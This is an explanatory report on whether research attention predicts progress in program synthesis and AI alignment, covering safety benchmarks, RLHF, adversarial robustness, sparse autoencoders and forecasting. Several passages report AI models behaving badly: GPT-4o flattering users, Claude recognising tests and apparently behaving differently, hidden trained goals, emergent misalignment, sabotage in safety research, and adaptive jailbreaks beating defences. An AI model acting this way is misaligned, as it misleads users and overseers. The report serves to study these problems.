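Chollet's forecast held up well at first. The 2020 winner used pure search, while GPT-3 scored zero when asked for the output grids directly. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt combined search with a language model by having GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each task and keeping those that reproduced the examples, as AlphaCode did.

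After that, the leading systems relied less on explicit programs. The 2024 contest winner mostly predicted the output grid directly. A prize-winning paper from the same contest, by Wen-Ding Li and colleagues, compared writing a program with direct prediction, using the same kind of network for both, and found that the two methods solved different tasks. Programs worked better for exact calculations and rules that combine several steps, while direct prediction worked better for fuzzier visual patterns.

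Jeremy Berman's two entries show this shift. In 2024 Berman had a language model write Python programs, score them on the examples and improve the best ones. For ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, Berman kept the cycle of scoring and revision but replaced the Python with English instructions, because many of the new rules were awkward to write as code.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with small interactive games whose rules the player must discover. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in March 2026 that people could solve all of them. By November, according to results that Mowshowitz collected, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are general-purpose models, and their scores don't show how often they wrote code to work out a game's rules.

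Whether program synthesis prevailed depends on what counts as a program. Chollet suggested that o3 succeeded by searching through possible chains of reasoning in words, which he regarded as a kind of program search. By that definition, the 2019 argument was correct, but almost any careful reasoning would count as program synthesis, so the forecast could hardly have been wrong. If program synthesis means only that the system writes and runs code, it was the leading approach until about 2024 and has since become one tool among several.

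### AlphaEvolve and verified code

The subfield's methods matter most where a computer can score a program. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a form of evolutionary program synthesis that uses Gemini models instead of random variation to change programs. It starts with a working program and a scoring function. The models propose changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the better ones become starting points for further changes.

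AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs seven multiplications for 2×2 matrices, and applying it twice gives $7 \times 7 = 49$. AlphaEvolve also sped up a component of Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

Novikov and colleagues, who built the system, tested its parts on two mathematical problems. Results got worse when they either removed the evolutionary process or used only a small language model. This is better evidence for the value of the older methods than a resemblance between techniques, though it covers only two problems. It also suggests that the earlier paper counts were a poor guide, because a line of research with 14 papers in 2020 would have ranked near the bottom of any list of growing AI topics.

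Language models have revived the goal of the 1970s as well. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that a computer could check. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, 44% in Verus, which checks Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, which leaves more of the proof to the author. On a related test, where models are given the program and only have to supply the proof, the best score in Dafny had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Today's models would probably do better.

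Decades of work on logic and verification produced the checking tools, and the recent gains came mainly from the models. Specifications are still a difficulty, because a proof shows only that the program meets its specification. MUSE's organisers had warned that writing a good specification is often as hard as writing the program.

Research on the classical methods also continues. *Presynthesis* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is about scaling program synthesis to larger problems.

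### Did the attention predict the gains?

Attention was at best a weak leading indicator of progress in the subfield's own methods. Theorem proving attracted researchers for two decades without producing a widely used tool. FlashFill, the biggest success, came from a single-author 2011 paper, before ExCAPE, SyGuS and MUSE began. The funding of the 2010s did come before better SyGuS scores, but those gains were limited to small, formal problems.

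Papers in 2017 suggested that the main advance in program synthesis would come from neural networks guiding a search through small special-purpose languages. The broad gains after 2021 came mostly from language modelling instead. A forecaster who followed those papers could have correctly predicted that computers would soon write useful programs from short descriptions, but would have been wrong about the method. In transfer learning and meta-learning too, researchers pursued a worthwhile goal but concentrated on methods other than the one that achieved it.

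The subfield may have contributed more through its people than through its tools. Matej Balog and Sebastian Nowozin, who worked on DeepCoder, and Pushmeet Kohli, who worked on RobustFill, later co-wrote AlphaEvolve. So did Swarat Chaudhuri, whom UW-Madison's *New CS research project will enable faster, better coding* names as one of PLINY's principal investigators. Jacob Devlin was the first author of RobustFill a year before he was the first author of BERT. A funder who judged the grants of the 2010s only by the tools they produced would miss this, but these examples don't show whether the researchers needed those grants for their later work.

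## Attention and results in alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals and stay within the limits that their developers intend. It is part of AI safety, a looser term that can also cover misuse, attacks and ordinary errors. Funders of alignment research choose among research agendas, each built on one idea of how a problem might be solved. Attention is much easier to measure than progress in this field because no agreed test shows whether an AI system is aligned. In program synthesis, by contrast, funders can at least check whether the programs pass their tests.

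### Papers, staff and money

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) keeps the largest count of AI safety articles. Its *AI safety* lists 11,829 English-language articles by American authors from 2019 to 2024 and puts them at 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. ETO defines the field very broadly. Its earlier survey, *The state of global AI safety research*, found clusters of papers on data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which many alignment researchers would not count as alignment research.

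Other counts use narrower definitions. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) looked only at papers on generative AI. The ETO figures in the table come from *Still a drop in the bucket*.

| Count | Period | Safety papers | Share of the papers searched |
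|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, all AI research in English | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% |
| Three conferences | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Strauss and colleagues, generative AI | January 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 | 12.5% |

Growth has been fast by both measures that track it over time. ETO's count rose by 312% between 2018 and 2023, and safety's share of conference papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Finer comparisons are risky. For example, ETO put the American share of articles at 30% for 2018–2023 and at 21% for 2019–2024. Moving the window by one year can't explain the fall, because the implied number of American articles also dropped, even though the new window covers years with more articles overall. A more likely cause is ETO's improved data on authors' employers, described in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

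Estimates of staff numbers depend just as much on whom the analyst counts. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety, up from 300 in 2022. It counts staff at organisations that focus on safety, so it misses many academics, as one reader objected. It also lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) counts more than 500 people on a single agenda, the routine adjustment of models' behaviour through further training, because it includes the company teams that do this work.

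Arb Research also estimates staff for narrower agendas and lists some of each one's papers and posts from the year.

| Agenda | Full-time staff | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering (working out the steps inside a network) | 100–200 | 33 |
| Safeguards (filters and monitors around a model) | Over 100 | 6 |
| Sparse coding (splitting a network's activity into readable parts) | 50–100 | 44 |
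| Reading models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour | 10–100 | 17 |
| Control (getting useful work from models that may be misaligned) | 5–50 | 22 |

Alignment research areas rank differently by staff than by papers. Safeguards research has at least as many people as sparse coding but about a seventh of the listed outputs, probably because companies do most of the safeguards work and publish little of it. Control had 22 outputs in 2025, but the conference survey found nine papers on it in eight years. Much alignment research appears in blog posts and reports that a search of conference papers misses.

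These figures are rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. A reader from AE Studio, a company covered in the review, found that the entry on the company's work gave what looked like invented titles for three real papers.

Money is even harder to divide by agenda. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records 79 grants worth $763.6 million. Of this, $326.1 million went to building up the field, for example through fellowships and new funds. Evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities, received $96.7 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, received only about $1 million. By the paper's calculation, it attracts 37 times as many papers as that sum would predict.

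That gap comes mostly from what was counted as funding. The $1 million leaves out the salaries of Anthropic's interpretability team and the $50 million that investors put into Goodfire, an interpretability company. Adding Goodfire's money alone would multiply the total by about 49 and close the gap. A funder who believed the original figure might conclude that interpretability was underfunded, when companies were already paying for most of it.

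### Why results are hard to score

Safety benchmarks exist, but a better score on one may only mean that the model is more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how common this is. They took 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each test to the same average and spread. They then looked for the weighting of the tests that best separated the models, a technique called principal component analysis. Model $i$'s capability score is

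$$c_i = \sum_j B_{ij} v_j$$

where $B_{ij}$ is its rescaled score on test $j$ and $v_j$ is the weight of that test. This single number captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which scores conversations by how well they match human preferences, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The average correlation between two ordinary capability tests was 0.68, so these two "alignment" benchmarks were much like additional capability tests. Scores on both also rose with the computation used in training, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.62 respectively.

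About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the work, sorts them as follows.

| Relation to capability | What the benchmarks measure |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Human preferences, truthfulness, some tests used in research on supervising AI, resistance to fixed sets of attacks |
| Weak | Bias, resistance to attacks that adapt to the model, most measures of whether a model's confidence fits its accuracy |
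| Negative | Avoiding flattery, lacking knowledge useful for weapons |

Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when a developer presents a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They advise safety researchers to focus on problems that larger models alone won't solve. If truthfulness scores rise because models get larger, a count of papers on truthfulness would seem to predict the rise even if none of the papers had helped.

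One reader pointed out that a correlation doesn't show how much a score changes. If five models score 50.1, 50.2, 50.3, 50.4 and 50.5 in order of capability, the rank correlation between score and capability is 1, but the 0.4-point difference is too small for a company to advertise as a safety advance.

Confounding is also a problem, because the companies that train the most capable models often do the most alignment training. Part of the correlation between capability and safety scores could therefore come from real safety work. As with the single capability score of Ho and colleagues, it is more informative to subtract the score that capability predicts and examine the remainder. A new technique can improve safety on a benchmark even if scores on that benchmark also rise with scale.

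The correlations are imprecise as well. With 26 models, the 95% interval around 0.62 runs from about 0.3 to 0.8, which includes values that Ren and colleagues treat as low (below 0.4). They also warn that the relation can change. Truthfulness seemed less tied to scale when models were weaker than it did by 2024, and they expected the same to happen with flattery.

Good scores have since also become harder to interpret, because more capable models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found signs that the model recognised a test in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

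Alignment has no general measure, so the best available evidence comes from agendas that have their own tests. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, the Georgetown centre that runs ETO, tracked research in robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Three well-documented agendas, one from each area, had different histories.

### Adversarial robustness

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a model fail. Changing the colours of a photograph by amounts too small to notice can make an image classifier label a dog as a truck. The standard defence, adversarial training, looks for the worst such change to each training image and teaches the network to classify the altered image correctly:

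$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $x$ is an image with correct label $y$, $\delta$ is the change to the image, and $L$ is the error. The limit $\epsilon$ is usually 8/255, so no colour value may change by more than 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

Adversarial machine learning has attracted a lot of research attention. ETO's *Adversarial machine learning* lists 8,984 articles by Chinese authors from 2019 to 2024, or 27% of the total, which implies about 33,000 worldwide. The conference survey classed 298 papers as safety research on adversarial robustness. Much of the difference comes from ETO's wider range of journals and topics.

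RobustBench, a public leaderboard that opened in 2020, tests defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. The table shows the percentage of images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, that leading models classified correctly under these attacks. The first two scores come from later tests of older models.

| Year | Model from | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Madry and colleagues | 44.0 |
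| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 59.5 |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 65.9 |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 66.6 |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 71.1 |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.7 |

Accuracy on attacked images rose by about seven points a year until 2020 and by two points a year after that. Good networks have long exceeded 99% on unaltered images, but perfect accuracy may not be the right target for attacked ones. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) estimates that people would also level off near 90%, because some attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer fits.

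Much of the improvement came from more data and larger networks. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs, and later teams trained on millions of synthetic images from generative models. The basic method is still the 2017 version of adversarial training. Better image generators came mainly from researchers who weren't working on robustness, much as transfer learning benefited from work on classifying ImageNet pictures.

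The leaderboard also does not show the long series of defences that failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and broke six completely and one partly. When Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, they tested more than 50 published models. In all but one case they found lower accuracy than the papers had reported, often by more than ten points.

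The same thing has happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences against prompts that make a model break its rules. In the original evaluations, almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defences. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Attention can lower measured progress in this subfield because some papers present attacks, and each successful attack removes gains that earlier papers had claimed. The remaining gains are therefore more trustworthy than most benchmark records. Not all of the 33,000 articles were attempts to raise the score, so dividing the gain by the number of papers would understate what the work on defences achieved.

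### Learning from human preferences

Learning from human preferences, now usually called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), had the opposite history. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down. They showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which one looked better. A reward model learned to give each clip a score $R$, so that the probability of a person preferring the first clip is

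$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

If the first clip scores two points higher, the reward model predicts that people will choose it 88% of the time. The agent then practises to earn higher scores from the model. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

A few groups applied the idea to language. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train models whose summaries people preferred to those of much larger models trained without it. In January 2022, OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). OpenAI first trained the model to imitate good answers written by people, then trained a reward model on people's rankings of its outputs, and finally used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward.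 People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where answers should use only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The papers came afterwards. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts preprints that mention RLHF or related terms.

| Year | RLHF preprints | Interpretability preprints |
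|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 69 |
| 2022 | 43 | 81 |
| 2023 | 275 | 125 |
| 2024 | 1,010 | 257 |
| 2025 | 1,777 | 657 |

At the end of 2021, RLHF ranked near the bottom of alignment research agendas by number of papers. Weeks later, it became OpenAI's standard way of training models to follow instructions. The number of RLHF papers surged later, in response to InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

The early counts are probably too low, because the search uses later vocabulary. One of its terms is DPO, a simpler method from 2023, and the search would probably miss the 2017 paper itself, which uses the phrase "human preferences". If there were several times as many early papers, the early literature would still be small, but the growth after 2022 would look less dramatic.

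Grant records would not have helped predict this progress either. The genealogy lists no grant specifically for this agenda. It does record that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest private donor, gave OpenAI $30 million for general support in March 2017, three months before Christiano and colleagues posted their paper. Companies did most of the decisive work, and none of their spending on it is listed under the agenda's name.

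Whether RLHF succeeded as alignment research depends on the test. It made models much more useful and somewhat more truthful. But its main measure of success is human preference, which Ren and colleagues found to rise with general capability, and people can prefer an answer for bad reasons. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users, and partly blamed an added reward based on users' ratings. RLHF solved the problem of getting a model to attempt what people ask. Researchers in 2017 had also hoped to use human feedback to judge answers that people can't evaluate well, but RLHF has not solved that problem.

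### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers want to read a model's internal activity directly, but a single artificial neuron often seems to respond to unrelated things, such as legal language and the colour blue. The usual explanation is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread across many of them.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again. It is a small extra network that takes a list of activity values $x$ from inside the model, turns it into a much longer list of features $f$, and then rebuilds $x$ from the features:

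$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad \hat{x} = W_2 f + b_2$$

$$\text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first part of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, the second rewards leaving most features at zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If the method works, each active feature corresponds to one concept that a person can name.

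The surge began in the autumn of 2023, when two groups showed that many such features in small language models were easy to interpret. In May 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening one of them made the model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in almost any conversation. That summer, Google DeepMind released more than 400 autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models so that researchers without large budgets could do this work too.

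Most of the early evidence showed that the features were readable, which turned out to be a weak test. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) found that features from untrained networks with random weights got similar readability scores to features from trained ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data with different random starting points, and in one large case only about 30% of the features matched.

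In 2025, three groups compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on practical tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used Gemma 2 models to test how well each method detects whether a text contains a given concept and steers the model to write about it. The detection score is an AUC, so random guessing gives 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and also reflects fluency and whether the model still follows the user's instruction.

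| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference-in-means method subtracts the model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average activity on texts with it. This method clearly beat the autoencoders at detecting concepts. It also steered the model poorly, so the weak steering result was not specific to autoencoders.

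In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on 113 datasets, including under conditions where readable features should help, such as few examples, wrong labels or a change in the type of text. They used held-out data to choose the best of several standard methods for each dataset, and adding autoencoder features to the options did not consistently improve the results. The features did better on some individual datasets, so a paper with only two or three examples could look convincing.

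The third test came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built the Gemma autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful requests, including disguised ones unlike those in the training data. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's activity values, was almost perfect. Classifiers based on a small number of autoencoder features did noticeably worse on the new kinds of request, and further training on conversations closed only about half of the gap. The team then gave this line of research a lower priority. Its negative result is more credible because the team had good reason to want a positive one.

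Defenders made two main replies. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, distinguished features that respond to a concept in the input from features that change the output. Choosing the second kind made steering two to three times as effective. On the *AxBench* scale, that would lift autoencoders from 0.165 to between 0.33 and 0.5, above difference in means but well below a simple prompt. *AxBench* found a similar effect in detection, where using labelled examples to choose features raised the score to 0.917.

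The other reply is that the tests measured the wrong thing. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that a probe needs labelled examples of what it looks for, whereas an autoencoder can reveal patterns that nobody thought to label. This fits the DeepMind team's experience that autoencoders helped them notice flaws in their own data. In 2025 Anthropic also asked four teams to find a hidden goal it had trained into a model, and three succeeded. Autoencoders were only one of the tools they had, so the exercise doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed. Kantamneni and colleagues had also found that simpler methods could match autoencoders at spotting bad labels and misleading patterns.

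Work on the agenda continued after the negative results. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* still estimated 50 to 100 staff, and it lists a critique titled "The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising". Preprints on interpretability more than doubled in 2025. That count covers the whole area, including the simple probes that did well in the tests, so some of the growth may have come from researchers switching methods.

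Since then, two groups have questioned the agenda's starting assumption. Nick Cammarata (2026) of Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that single neurons are mostly understandable. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activity count separately. On this view, a neuron that seems to mix two concepts may represent one with positive activity and the other with negative activity.

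Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This is a weaker claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times. If either result holds across models, researchers may get many of the benefits they sought from autoencoders without training an extra network. Neither result has yet been compared with simple methods the way autoencoders were in 2025, and researchers in this subfield have been misled before by relying on readability alone.

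A funder in mid-2024 could have seen the surge in attention, the readable features and the lack of comparisons with simpler methods. As with meta-learning, an early re-test would have cost little, since *AxBench* and Kantamneni et al. both used open models that a university group can run.

### Training for good character

In a newer agenda, researchers try to give models good values that carry over to situations their developers did not foresee. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, with both favorable and unfavorable results coming from Anthropic.

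In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues ran experiments on older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested it in fictional scenarios where it faced a dilemma itself and could misbehave. Its rate of misbehaviour fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why.

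In one study, training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve the results of separate audits, which measured the outcome of interest. Anyone who compared the study's two kinds of training only on the test could have concluded that both worked.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This general judgment about several efforts is compatible with what Kutasov and colleagues measured in particular ones, since some kinds of training may generalize widely while most do not.

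Lindsey's remark gives forecasters a better guide to a typical project, while the experiments show what the best projects might achieve. Kutasov and colleagues' method would need to work on newer models and on tests its developers had not seen before its success could count as typical. Newer models are better at recognising tests, which would make a score near zero harder to interpret.

### What a few cases can support

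Three agendas can disprove the simple rule that more attention means more progress. RLHF had a small literature but wasn't a weak agenda, and adversarial robustness drew tens of thousands of papers without fast gains. But three cases are too few to estimate how often a surge in attention precedes success. Even if all three surges had led to large gains, that would be compatible with any true success rate above about 37%, since a rate of 37% produces three successes in a row one time in 20.

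These agendas were picked for their interest, so they can't represent alignment research as a whole, and more careful measurement would not remove that bias. Re-tests of crowded subfields have the same problem. Each agenda here is well known and has a public test, which makes its history easy to tell. Agent foundations, a mathematical study of idealised agents, has 27 papers in the conference survey but no benchmark, so nobody can score it in the same way. Control is too young to judge.

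Researchers also judged the agendas by different standards: RLHF by whether people liked the answers, robustness by accuracy against the strongest known attacks, and autoencoders by whether they beat the best alternative. RLHF would look much less successful if the test were honesty under pressure. Autoencoders might look better if the test were finding problems that nobody had suspected, but researchers still have no standard benchmark for that.

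## Forecasting which alignment agendas will deliver

Nobody can score a forecast that an alignment agenda will "succeed" until the forecaster defines success and sets a deadline. *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?*, a prediction market, shows the problem. It was about an OpenAI team that aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superhuman AI by July 2027. The answer depended on public statements by Yudkowsky, a long-standing alignment researcher, but the rules also allowed a "no" if the team broke up first. The market resolved to "no", but that alone doesn't show whether the research was failing or the company had reorganised.

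### Three ways to score an agenda

One option is to require a good result on a held-out audit, a test that the method's developers never see. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, offer a model for this. They had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten known failures, such as deception and giving in to users' false beliefs. The agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure, measured as the share of the possible improvement achieved:

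$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

If training raises a model's score from 60% to 80%, it has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues kept another benchmark hidden from the agents and used it to choose among the leading methods. They then ran a separate audit, in which an AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The audit was a fair test because they had not used it to choose anything. They also rejected methods that damaged the model's ordinary abilities.

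Adoption by a leading laboratory is another possible criterion. It was easy to observe for RLHF, but companies now keep many methods secret, and they may adopt a method because it makes a product more useful. A funder could instead require a gain that survives a controlled re-test. That guards against weak baselines, but somebody has to pay for the re-test, and the forecast can't resolve without it.

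A forecast that can be scored might read: "By the end of 2028, a method from this agenda will close a quarter of the gap on a named audit, using a model that the method's developers did not choose."

### How much a surge should change the forecast

Suppose that 20 of 100 agendas deliver, and that a surge of papers occurs in 60% of those that deliver and 40% of those that don't. These numbers are invented. Twelve successful agendas and 32 unsuccessful ones then have a surge, so the chance that a surging agenda delivers is

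$$P(\text{deliver} \mid \text{surge}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.12}{0.44} \approx 0.27$$

A surge in research attention raises an agenda's chance of success only from 20% to 27%, and the absence of a surge lowers it to 14%. The table keeps the surge rate among successful agendas at 60% and shows that a surge is more informative when fewer unsuccessful agendas have one.

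| Unsuccessful agendas that surge | All agendas that surge, out of 100 | Chance that a surging agenda delivers |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 44 | 27% |
| 20% | 28 | 43% |
| 10% | 20 | 60% |
| 5% | 16 | 75% |

Setting a higher threshold for what counts as a surge helps only if it excludes a larger share of failures than of successes. If the rates of surges among successes and failures both halve, to 30% and 20%, the chance of success after a surge stays at 27%.

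The Brier score measures how much a surge in research attention improves forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better. Forecasting 20% for every agenda scores 0.160. Forecasting 27% for agendas that surged and 14% for the rest improves the score only to 0.156. If just 10% of unsuccessful agendas surged, the score would improve to 0.120.

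Timing could remove even the small benefit. Suppose six of the 12 successful agendas surged only after they had delivered, as RLHF did. A forecaster would then have seen six early surges among the successes and 32 among the failures. The chance of success after an early surge would be 16%, below the base rate.

Nobody knows the real surge rates in alignment research. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 60% and 40%, an analyst would need nearly 100 agendas of each kind with settled outcomes. The field has far fewer, so forecasters have looked for other evidence.

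### Expert surveys

Experts may know which problems are ready to be solved before published papers show it. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. Importance meant whether solving an area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Tractability meant whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. An area's "promise" score is the product of its two average ratings. The table shows some of the results, with the number of raters in brackets.

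| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.3 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.7 |
| Testing and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.5 |
| Control of untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.0 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.8 |

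The ranking is fragile. Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and 29 areas had too few ratings to rank. The top area would have dropped to sixth if one of the three people who rated its importance had given it a 3 instead of a 5. Respondents also chose the categories they knew best, so many of them probably rated their own line of work.

The survey has no track record yet. Its two-year horizon ends around the beginning of 2027. Even then, the tractability answers can be checked only for areas that received about $10 million in extra funding, because the question assumes that much. The importance question is not about whether the research will succeed.

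Earlier interviews, held between March 2023 and February 2024 according to *Big Picture AI Safety*, give a little evidence of the experts' track record. *What should AI safety be trying to achieve* reports that participants were most excited about mechanistic interpretability (working out the steps inside a network), tests of models' outward behaviour, and governance research. Sparse autoencoders, a leading interpretability method of that period, later did poorly against simpler alternatives. I count this only weakly against the experts, because they gave no probabilities and interpretability includes many other methods.

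Experts can also fail to anticipate important results. In 2025, researchers found that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before publication found it highly unexpected. Owain Evans, who worked on the original study, told 80,000 Hours that this was "a little survey". The researchers already knew the result was surprising, so the survey is weak evidence of how well experts predict ordinary results.

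*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) tested forecasts of more routine work. Researchers and ten AI models predicted the results of six AI safety experiments, and both were often wrong, even though the human forecasters included the person running each experiment.

### Panels and prediction markets

Forecasting panels and prediction markets produce probabilities that can be scored once the questions resolve. But few questions about alignment agendas have resolved, so there is no useful record of how accurately these methods choose between agendas.

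Prediction markets also need traders. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* reports that early health questions on Kalshi, an American exchange, attracted an average of only $8,000 each. One market gave a 3% chance that German COVID cases would pass 35,000 in a week in December 2021, and they did. Unlikely events sometimes happen, so this miss alone proves little, but the article reports several big misses. A question about an alignment agenda would probably interest fewer traders and take years to resolve.

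Even an accurate prediction market may not help anyone decide what to work on. In a discussion under *How to make prediction markets useful for alignment work*, one alignment researcher says that a forecast of total funding would not change their plans, but a forecast that others were likely to solve interpretability might, because the researcher could then work on something that complements it.

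*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* makes a broader complaint about value for money. It estimates that effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, has spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and argues that the benefits are hard to find. Even a well-calibrated panel could be poor value for money if funders ignored its forecasts.

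### Language models that predict research results

Language models have a much larger record because they can be tested on thousands of past results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could predict which of two competing ideas from conference papers did better on most of the benchmarks. The model was GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 pairs of ideas and allowed to search papers published before June 2024. It was right on 77% of 1,585 pairs that each included an idea from after that date.

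Without this training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, even with the same search tool. An answer counted as correct only if the model gave the same answer when the two ideas were in reverse order, so random guessing would score 25%.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts to judge 45 harder pairs on five topics, one of which was alignment. A majority vote of five experts was right on 22 pairs (48.9%). The best expert on each topic, identified afterwards from the same answers, together got 27 (60.0%), and the trained system got 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the system's 95% interval is about 50% to 77%, so its lead of two pairs over the best experts is weak evidence that it is better. The experts spent only nine minutes on each pair, and a funder would presumably take longer.

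The system was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%), each comparing an unpublished idea with an existing method. It could not have memorised the answers, because the ideas were unpublished, but the interval is again wide, from about 47% to 78%. A fair comparison would also need the score of a simple rule such as "the existing method wins", which the paper doesn't give.

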